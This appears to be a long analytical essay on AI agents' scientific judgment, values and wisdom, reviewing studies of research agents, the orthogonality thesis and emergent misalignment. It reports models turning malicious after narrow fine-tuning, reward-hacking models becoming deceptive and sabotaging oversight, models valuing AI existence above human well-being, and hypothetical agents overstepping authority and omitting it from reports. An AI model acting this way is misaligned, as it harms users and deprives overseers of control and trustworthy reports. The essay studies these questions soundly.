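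Models can apparently assess a piece of evidence when that is the task. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how much models changed their belief in a hypothesis after each finding. If the hypothesis is that a drug makes a gene more active, a finding that a related drug does so should raise confidence, and the opposite finding should lower it. Every model's average change was in the right direction, and most models gave little weight to inconclusive results. During a longer task, however, models often do not act on their assessment of the evidence.

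A harness may help with this. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its work, tested hypotheses and collected evidence but never explicitly updated a belief. When the researchers gave the agent a protocol that tied every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence, it completed every step, including the belief updates. This doesn't show that it updated its beliefs well.

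Ríos-García and colleagues are more pessimistic about harnesses. In their analysis, the harness accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. However, they compared two general-purpose harnesses, neither of which required the agent to revise its beliefs. Their better evidence comes from an experiment that started agents with steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results on routine procedures, but on the harder tasks, including identifying unknown substances, agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

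These agents are still mostly reckoning by Smith's standard. They can detect when a hypothesis conflicts with the world, but they do not reliably treat the conflict as a reason to change the hypothesis. These results do not suggest that the limit is permanent.

### Two unpublished papers

A scientist also has to judge which idea deserves another week, how much evidence is enough, and whether a result is worth anyone's attention. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these skills with a method they call shadow evaluation. It works as follows:

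1. The testers find a good research paper that is not yet public, so that an agent cannot have trained on it or look it up.
2. The paper's authors write down its main question without hinting at how to answer it.
3. An agent researches the question and writes its own paper.
4. The original authors review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Personas is about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by adjusting the model's parameters. TabPFN is about designing an alarm that goes off when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old.

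For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 of API credit (which pays for use of the model), computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. The original authors gave these scores:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
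| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected most to its main conclusion. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre.

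The agents' engineering was much better. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. In a survey before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

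### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged the standard for publishable research. They drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data.
- They responded uncreatively to problems. When a reviewer criticised an experiment, they usually added caveats or made a smaller claim instead of designing a better experiment.
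- They rarely backtracked far enough. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never started afresh.
- They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of their API credit unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it.
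- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the agents ignored rules about exploration that they had acknowledged earlier.

Overlooking a page limit on the fifth day may be more a problem of memory than of judgment. The researchers disagreed about whether the other failures came from poor judgment, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early idea.

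The agents' clearest failure of judgment was in how they used the AI reviews. Their own review process never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later considered most serious. But it listed those flaws among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

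To check whether the harness had caused the agent's mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's harness, Codex. The new agent made most of the same mistakes. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

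### How much two rejections can show

Two questions are a very small sample, and both concern AI research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they might have been unsympathetic to a different approach. Reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. However, readers can assess Nguyen's criticism of the TabPFN paper for themselves, and it would be just as damaging if a person had written the paper.

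The harness may have made things worse. A bug forced it to reset the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that the work had failed, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study.

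The study is also limited because no human researcher attempted the questions in six days. The original authors spent months on their work, and many good scientists would also have produced a weak paper in a week. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped, because the reviewers objected to the agents' choices and the agents did not use the resources they had. This argument is persuasive for the Claude runs but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money.

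### The same model with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better on another research project. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that used it to look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and helping users get around safety rules. For each one, they tried a training method, measured the result on public benchmarks and tried again.

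The agents found methods that reduced all ten. The best also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not used during the search, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, they closed 85% of the "deception safety gap", compared with 20% for human researchers.

Both projects required programming, experiments and days of independent work. A major difference is that the safety agents could measure whether an idea had worked. An agent that gives up on a method too early loses little if it can test another and compare the scores. The paper gives the ability to measure results as a reason for choosing the task, and contrasts the task with problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers.

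People did much of what Weizenbaum calls choosing when they selected the ten behaviours and the benchmarks that represented them. The agents then did very well at deciding which methods scored best. Tests on unfamiliar benchmarks show that the agents had not merely found tricks for raising one score. But they did not have to judge whether deception was the right problem to work on, or whether the benchmarks captured what people mean by it.

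### Learning scientists' taste

Besides training models on measurable outcomes, developers can collect people's verdicts and train a model to predict them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, did this for research taste, the sense of which ideas are promising. They had language models propose hypotheses based on the questions in recent papers, then asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses. 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings.

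The researchers used these to train Qwen3-14B, a small language model, to give each idea a score, s. The probability that a scientist will rate idea A above idea B is then:

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two ideas with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 0.8 higher, its chance rises to 69%. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the idea the scientist preferred gets a higher score, with a larger gap if her ratings were further apart. Bao and colleagues then tested how often the model could pick the higher-rated idea from pairs it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time.

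| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Likelihood of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Small model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best of three leading models for predicting human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The untrained judges did badly partly because they gave most ideas similar, fairly good ratings. These judges date from 2025, so later models may do better. Bao and colleagues found that when one reviewer of conference papers preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. The trained models beat that figure, although rating short ideas and reviewing full papers are different tasks.

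*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations instead of ratings. A model trained to predict which papers would have more impact could also do so for papers from later years and from fields it had not trained on. A second model, trained to propose ideas that the first would rate highly, produced ideas judged more promising than those of strong general-purpose models. This second result is weaker evidence than the predictions about real papers, because the first model's ratings had guided the second model's training.

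These results are evidence against the view that taste is too subtle to learn from data, but they also raise the problem of inherited verdicts again. Bao and colleagues found that scientists preferred ideas resembling their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A model that predicts their preferences perfectly will reproduce both tendencies. Citations have a similar drawback, because researchers cite popular topics more than neglected ones, and a wrong paper can receive many citations. Neither preferences nor citations show which rejected ideas would have worked.

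### Where a training signal is missing

Judgment looks most trainable where people have recorded many verdicts on similar cases or where someone can check the result. Rating news sites and predicting scientists' preferences fit the first description, and changing one's mind in response to evidence could fit the second. For example, when an agent in a simulated laboratory has to identify the metals in a liquid, the designers know the answer, so a program can check whether the agent rejected each wrong metal after a test ruled it out. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest using their tasks this way, to train the reasoning process as well as the final answer.

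Knowing when to abandon a project is harder to teach. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that scientific papers mostly report what worked and leave out the recipes that failed, the materials that several laboratories quietly gave up on, and the moment when someone realised that a promising idea was hopeless. (Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka worked on both this paper and the study of agents that ignore evidence, so the two are not independent.) Bao and colleagues found that all the language models they tested were less likely than scientists to propose that two things are unrelated, perhaps because journals publish few such findings.

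Some of this information is missing only because nobody wrote it down. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a model on unpublished records that included failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model's suggestions for new attempts succeeded more often than those of experienced chemists. Laboratories that kept and shared such records could supply a training signal that published papers do not.

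Training an agent to do open-ended research would require verdicts on whole projects. A shadow evaluation takes an agent several days and an expert reviewer hours or days, and it produces only a handful of scores, far too few for reinforcement learning. AI reviewers would be much cheaper. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in them because the AI reviews found real flaws, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Before using AI reviewers for training, a developer would need to know whether they can recognise a good paper.

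Judgment could also improve without a signal of its own, if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. The shadow evaluations provide slight evidence of this: in early trials, turning off the model's reasoning made its literature reviews and writing much worse. But the main failures were the same with reasoning on or off.

Choosing which problem to work on has the weakest training signal of all. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid batteries, where an AI system can search for materials that conduct ions well, remain stable or are easy to manufacture. A person must first judge which of these is holding the field back. If she chooses conductivity and finds a better conductor, the project will look like a success even if manufacturing was the real obstacle. Nobody will see what a project on manufacturing would have achieved, so there is no correct answer to train on.

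## Values

The battery problem a researcher should work on depends partly on what she wants. If she wants cheaper electric cars, she may choose manufacturing, and if she wants a quick publication, she may choose conductivity. Her values are the goals she pursues and the considerations she reliably gives weight to. Two researchers with equally good judgment can choose different problems because their values differ. The common claim that AI systems have no values can mean at least four different things.

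### Four ways to lack values

An AI system may have no goals. AlphaFold's training, for example, reduced the errors in its predictions, but the finished network does nothing to make its next prediction more accurate or to get anyone to use it.

A system may have a goal that someone else chose. AlphaZero plays to win at chess because DeepMind rewarded winning. People also have goals they didn't choose, since evolution made us seek food and our parents taught us table manners. A clearer difference is that people can reject a goal. A girl whose parents raised her to take over the family farm can decide to become a nurse, but AlphaZero has no way to consider any goal except winning.

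A system's preferences may be inconsistent. For example, a travel assistant might recommend the train over the bus, the bus over the plane, and the plane over the train. Whichever it suggests, it ranks another option higher, so nobody could work out what it values. The same is true if its ranking reverses whenever someone rewords the question.

Finally, a system may not care about anything, which was Haugeland's complaint about computers. A thermostat has a goal and pursues it consistently, but it doesn't care whether the room is cold.

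Researchers can test whether a system has goals, whether it can question them and whether its preferences are consistent, but they may not be able to test whether it cares. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI system's advice has the most reason to worry about the system's goals and consistency, because these affect what it recommends.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that even a very intelligent system might not work out good values for itself. According to his orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so in principle more or less any level of intelligence could go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of Bostrom's examples is a highly intelligent machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

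Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates how narrow this definition is with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore highly intelligent in his sense of the word.

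The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not store a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not imply that AI systems will probably have strange goals, or that developers will find it easy to give them good ones. But Bostrom added that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Language models make that claim less obvious, because they learn a great deal about human values from text before anyone trains them to pursue a goal.

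### Can a general intelligence keep a foolish goal?

The thesis is a premise in a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

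They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. Their objection runs like this:

1. The first premise concerns general intelligence. A superintelligence is like a human mind but much better in virtually every domain.
2. The second premise concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal.
3. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between its premises is invalid, so one meaning has to work for both.
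4. General intelligence does not work. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes on moral grounds, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. The second premise would then need a new defence.
5. Instrumental intelligence does not work either. A Go program that only looks for good moves is no threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the board and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. If it can do that, it should also be able to ask whether winning at Go matters.
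6. There is therefore no single meaning of "intelligence" that makes both premises true.

To illustrate the fifth step, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts it might have. People who warn of existential risk suppose it could think, "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but they do not seem to expect it to think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

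The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could consider both thoughts and would simply reject the second. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways a machine might keep a bad goal, and he answers each:

- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that people can.
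- It might be able to reflect but never do so. He considers this an open question that could depend on the machine's design.
- It might reflect but not revise its goals. He thinks this is what would usually happen.
- It might revise its goals but not act on the new ones. He rules this out too, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

His argument for the third answer is that reflection requires a standard. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and keeping its present goal will nearly always lead to more of them, so it keeps it. It would switch if a more powerful AI promised it a huge heap of paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise, but it would still be acting for the sake of the paperclips.

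David Hume argued in the 18th century that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. An anthropologist may understand what a taboo forbids and why, yet feel no urge to obey it. Similarly, being able to question a goal does not give an agent a motive to change it. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis fits well with Hume's view but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them.

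Häggström's reply works best for a machine with a single goal. Most people have several goals and judge some of them by the others. A woman who wants to be rich and also to be a good mother may turn down a promotion, and over time she may stop wanting to be rich. A machine with several values could revise one in light of the rest, much as Müller and Cannon expect, but the result would depend on the values it started with. A machine that cared only about paperclips and stamps could keep revising how much it valued each without ever becoming kind. Müller and Cannon give a good reason to think that general intelligence makes goals open to question, but not to think that questioning them would lead to good ones.

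### The moral realist's answer

Moral realists would deny that a machine can judge goals only by the goals it already has, because they believe some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. If it is a fact that killing people to make paperclips is wrong, a superintelligent machine might discover this as it would discover a fact about prime numbers, and stop doing it.

Häggström points out that this requires three claims to be true together:

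- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any such agent that learns it will act on it.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It has a distinguished history, since Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Häggström concedes that if all three claims are true, his reply to Müller and Cannon mostly fails, because he had assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the moral realist disputes. But philosophers disagree about all three claims, and he is sceptical of the combination.

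Bostrom also argues that even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them fully. A realist could reply that such a machine is not generally intelligent. That may be right, but the machine could still harm people who got in its way.

Even a machine that obeyed the true morality might not protect us. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom discussed in 2014. If only pleasure has value, the machine might have a moral duty to convert all matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

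This dispute concerns machines that do not exist yet. Language models can already discuss ethics at length, so researchers can ask whether anything in their behaviour resembles stable values.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the view that a language model has no values and only repeats opinions from its training text. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

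They then tried to fit each model's answers with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the model prefers it. Because the answers varied, they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ (phi) converts a distance into a probability using the standard bell curve. If both spreads are 1 and the means are equal, the model should choose x half the time. If x's mean is 1 higher, the model should choose x about 76% of the time, and if it is 3 higher, about 98%. When the formula fits well, the preferences have a consistent order.

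The researchers also looked for cycles like the travel assistant's. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are cycles. Larger models were also more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" as the models grow. They report some disturbing examples, including models that valued the existence of AI systems above human well-being.

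The study is good evidence that models' preferences are not a jumble, but consistency is not enough for values. If a program always preferred the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet, its preferences would never form a cycle, but nobody would think it valued the alphabet. A system's preferences must also guide its actions, and these questions tested only stated preferences.

The method can also make a model look steadier than it would seem to a user. If a model always answers "A", swapping the options and averaging the results will make it look indifferent between them. Averaging is a sensible way to remove a bias towards the first option, but a user who asks once gets a single answer that still reflects the bias. Larger models had less of this problem because their answers were more consistent across different versions of a question.

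*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* tested the effect of presentation, using scenarios from the Moral Machine, a project about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers kept the dilemmas the same and changed only how the prompt labelled things. Even very small changes could alter their conclusions about which moral preferences a model had. Part of the trouble with one small model, Llama 2 7B, was that it did not reliably follow the instructions. Larger models seemed able to understand the format but still had trouble with the dilemmas. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models may be steadier.

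These results are compatible. A model can reliably prefer health to illness and still give unstable answers when two options are almost equally good, because a small nudge can then change its choice. People's survey answers also depend on the wording. But hard moral cases often involve options that are close in value, so a model's preferences may be least stable in the cases where users most need advice.

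### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Another way to test whether a model's values are stable is to train it further and see what changes. Developers call this fine-tuning when they train a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later investigated how general the effect was and what caused it in an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

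They worked as follows:

1. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance.
2. They had it write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question.
3. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.
4. They asked every copy 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples by hand. An answer counted as misaligned if it expressed a malicious wish to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

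Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. A copy trained only to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user who needed money quickly asked it for ideas. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because training on absurd answers made more of the model's replies absurd, and the graders did not count those as misaligned.

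Other kinds of training had different effects:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers | Broad misalignment in many fields |
| Learning to cheat the scoring on real programming tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and more sabotage of human oversight |
| Data written by people instead of a model | Broad misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned |
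| 200 harmless examples, after training on insecure code | The misalignment disappeared |

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training and tested whether these controlled the behaviour. The most important one responded to toxic characters in text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the retrained copies suppressed their misalignment. Some copies of o3-mini rewarded for wrong answers described themselves in their written reasoning as playing a "bad boy" character.

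A plausible interpretation is that the model had already learned from its original text what malicious characters are like, and that learning to give bad advice made it act like one without teaching it any new goals. This would explain why so little data could cause the change and even less could reverse it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad, but some questions draw much worse answers than others. They could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so some of the weakness seems to have been there already.

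A test of a model's values may be measuring the values of the character it usually plays, and modest retraining could make it play a different one. A person who switched from giving honest advice to recommending bank robbery, then back again after 200 examples, would not seem to have firm values. But the comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning changes a model's parameters directly, which is closer to altering someone's brain than to exposing her to bad company. Most users cannot fine-tune a model, so it matters more to them whether its values stay the same from one conversation to the next.

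The experiments also bear on the orthogonality thesis. The retrained copies were still capable enough to answer coherently and had presumably kept most of what GPT-4o had learned about right and wrong, yet they recommended crimes. This supports Hume's distinction between knowing what is good and wanting to do it, at least for models of this kind. It doesn't refute Müller and Cannon, because GPT-4o is not superintelligent and nobody asked the retrained copies to reconsider their values.

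### From acceptable answers to moral competence

Researchers have usually tested models' ethics by checking their verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing tests focus mainly on whether a model agrees with people about carefully chosen scenarios. In a 2026 paper in Nature, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors called for tests of moral competence instead. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, explained in a UAB Reporter article (2026) that moral performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

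Good performance is easy to find. According to May, recent studies found that many people prefer an AI's moral reasoning to that of other people, and even to that of the ethics columnist of The New York Times. But models have trained on most published moral puzzles, together with what philosophers wrote about them, so a good answer may come from memory. The paper's proposals for better tests are:

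- Write new cases that are unlikely to appear in the training data and that resist guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One example involves a convoluted family arrangement and artificial insemination.
- Ask the same question in several wordings and formats. In one earlier study, models gave opposite answers to identical questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.
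- Change the details of each case, including some that matter morally and some that do not.
- Develop separate tests for different cultures, since moral norms vary and companies sell the same models around the world.

In May's example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added, but not when the day changes. Changing details in this way can also reveal whether a model understands an arithmetic problem about kiwis. However, someone has to decide which details are relevant, and people disagree about this more often in ethics than in arithmetic.

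May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he says future ones might. He and his co-authors argue that competence is the best evidence that a system will keep behaving well across many cases. That seems right for advice. A model that can tell which facts matter is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar request about organ transplants than one that has memorised good answers.

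But a system can have moral competence in May's sense without having good values. A skilled con artist may understand very well what would hurt or reassure her victim, and would do well on these tests. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but a system may have that ability and not use it. To learn what a system values, testers also need to observe what it does when acting well conflicts with finishing its task.

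### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes two broad approaches to giving a model values. A developer can train the model to follow clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivate good values and the judgment to apply them. Anthropic mostly chose the second. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. The new 84-page constitution, published in January, gives the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants.

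Anthropic's main argument is that a model that understands why it should act in a certain way can apply broad principles to unfamiliar cases where no specific rule fits. Similarly, deciding whether the rule applies to the army truck in the park requires asking what the rule is for. Emergent misalignment suggests another reason to explain rules. If training a model to give bad advice about cars can change how it behaves elsewhere, training it to follow an unexplained rule might also teach it something broader than the developer intended. A model trained to refuse every medical question might become more careful, or it might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the user. Explaining the reason for the rule could make the model more likely to learn the intended lesson, though this is speculation.

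Anthropic accepts that rules still have advantages. They make a model's behaviour more predictable, and outsiders can more easily check whether it has broken one. The constitution therefore keeps a few hard constraints, including a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). This is reasonable because a fixed rule does little harm where exceptions are almost never justified and a single mistake could be disastrous.

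Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution names Claude as its main audience and discusses with Claude the reasons for its values. If Hume was right, a model could understand all of these reasons and remain unmoved. But Azar reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, to generate examples and to rank the model's responses. Training can change what a model tends to do, whether or not it finds the reasons convincing.

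The resulting values would still come from Anthropic, just as AlphaZero's goal came from DeepMind. Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can discuss objections to its values, but those discussions may not affect what it does.

### Bad values or poor judgment

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents had exceeded their authority. Such behaviour could come from bad values or poor judgment, and the action alone often doesn't reveal which.

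Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its customer database, and the agent also changes a database that belongs to a supplier. If it thought both databases belonged to the company, it made a factual mistake. If it knew the supplier's database was off limits but wrongly decided that this case was an emergency, it showed poor judgment. If it gives no weight to limits that keep it from finishing a task, the problem is its values. Anthropic's constitution similarly attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values into good actions.

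Testers can separate these explanations by repeating the task under different conditions. If the agent stops changing the supplier's database once it is told who owns the database, ignorance was probably the cause. If it changes the database only when delay would cause harm, it may be weighing the right considerations badly. If it changes the database even when nothing is urgent, and then omits the change from its report, a misunderstanding is unlikely.

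Bad values in this sense need not involve malice. Training that rewards finished tasks and rarely penalises overstepping could produce an agent that wishes nobody harm but treats permission as an obstacle. Wang and colleagues' experiment with cheating on programming tasks may be an example, because the model became more deceptive but not broadly malicious. Clearer instructions should help an agent that misunderstood its limits, but an agent that gives its limits no weight needs different training or a barrier it cannot cross.

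## Wisdom

An agent with good values can still handle a hard case badly. A doctor may want only what is best for her patient, but not know what that is and not realize that she doesn't know. Avoiding such failures takes wisdom. Psychologists have studied wisdom for about thirty years and still disagree about whether it is a kind of knowledge, a way of reasoning or partly a form of goodness.

### Problems that analysis cannot solve

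"If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," wrote Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*. The group includes psychologists who study wisdom and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which are problems that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. They list seven kinds:

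| Kind of problem | Why analysis fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake have no common scale | Choosing between a career abroad and living near an ailing parent |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what the person wants | Deciding whether to have a child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or give them non-arbitrary probabilities | Planning a school for the jobs of 2070 |
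| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | Picking a dry day for a wedding a year ahead |
| Non-stationary | The process changes over time, so old data mislead | Predicting what teenagers will buy |
| Out of distribution | The situation is far beyond past experience | Treating the first patients with an unknown disease |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take an infeasible amount of computing | Playing perfect chess |

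In the first two kinds the goal is unclear, in the next four the probabilities are unclear, and the last takes too much work to calculate. The list is probably too broad a guide to where wisdom is needed, because nobody can calculate perfect chess, yet narrow systems play it far better than any wise person. Wisdom seems most necessary when the goal is unclear, because nobody can work out what to want just by computing more. It also matters when a situation is unfamiliar, since somebody has to notice that the usual methods may not work.

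### Managing one's own methods

Johnson and colleagues divide wisdom into object-level strategies and metacognition. Object-level strategies produce possible answers. They include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation arose and might unfold, and formal tools such as a medical risk score. These strategies often conflict ("look before you leap", but "he who hesitates is lost"), so a wise person also needs metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking. This involves finding the information a strategy needs, choosing between strategies that disagree, and checking that the result is sensible.

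One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she does not understand. A junior colleague knows the patient's history better than she does. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. She recognises that her usual methods do not fit the case. This is intellectual humility, and it tells her that she needs more information.
2. She asks her colleague what he thinks, which supplies the missing input.
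3. She now has two conflicting rules, "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts". To choose between them, she considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes her colleague's knowledge less relevant. She decides that it is relevant and accepts his view.
4. She checks the result. Johnson and colleagues end the example before this task, but it is easy to add. If the colleague's plan includes a drug that could stop this patient's heart, she should reject it, however convincing his reasons were.

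None of these steps requires Daphne to know more cardiology. A doctor who knew even more than she does could skip them all and harm the patient.

Metacognitive strategies can conflict too. Humility is a reason for Daphne to consult someone, but a patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait. A rule for when to consult would need another rule for when to apply it, which is Kant's regress again. Wisdom of this kind therefore depends on judgment and cannot replace it.

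### Whether a wise person has to be good

The psychologist Robert Sternberg's balance theory (1998) includes a moral aim in its definition of wisdom. In Johnson and colleagues' summary, a wise person uses her knowledge and skill for the common good, guided by positive ethical values. She balances her own interests against those of other people and society, and the short term against the long, and she decides whether to adapt to her surroundings, change them or find new ones. The Berlin model has no such aim and, according to *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, defines wisdom as expert knowledge about the important and difficult issues of human life, including an awareness that people's values differ and that life is unpredictable.

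Another of Johnson and colleagues' examples shows how this choice affects who counts as wise. Ron is a political consultant who prepares for an election by imagining that his candidate has lost and working out why. Suppose the candidate plans to jail his opponents if he wins. Ron still looks wise if wisdom is a set of strategies, because his planning is as skilful as before, but Sternberg would call him clever rather than wise.

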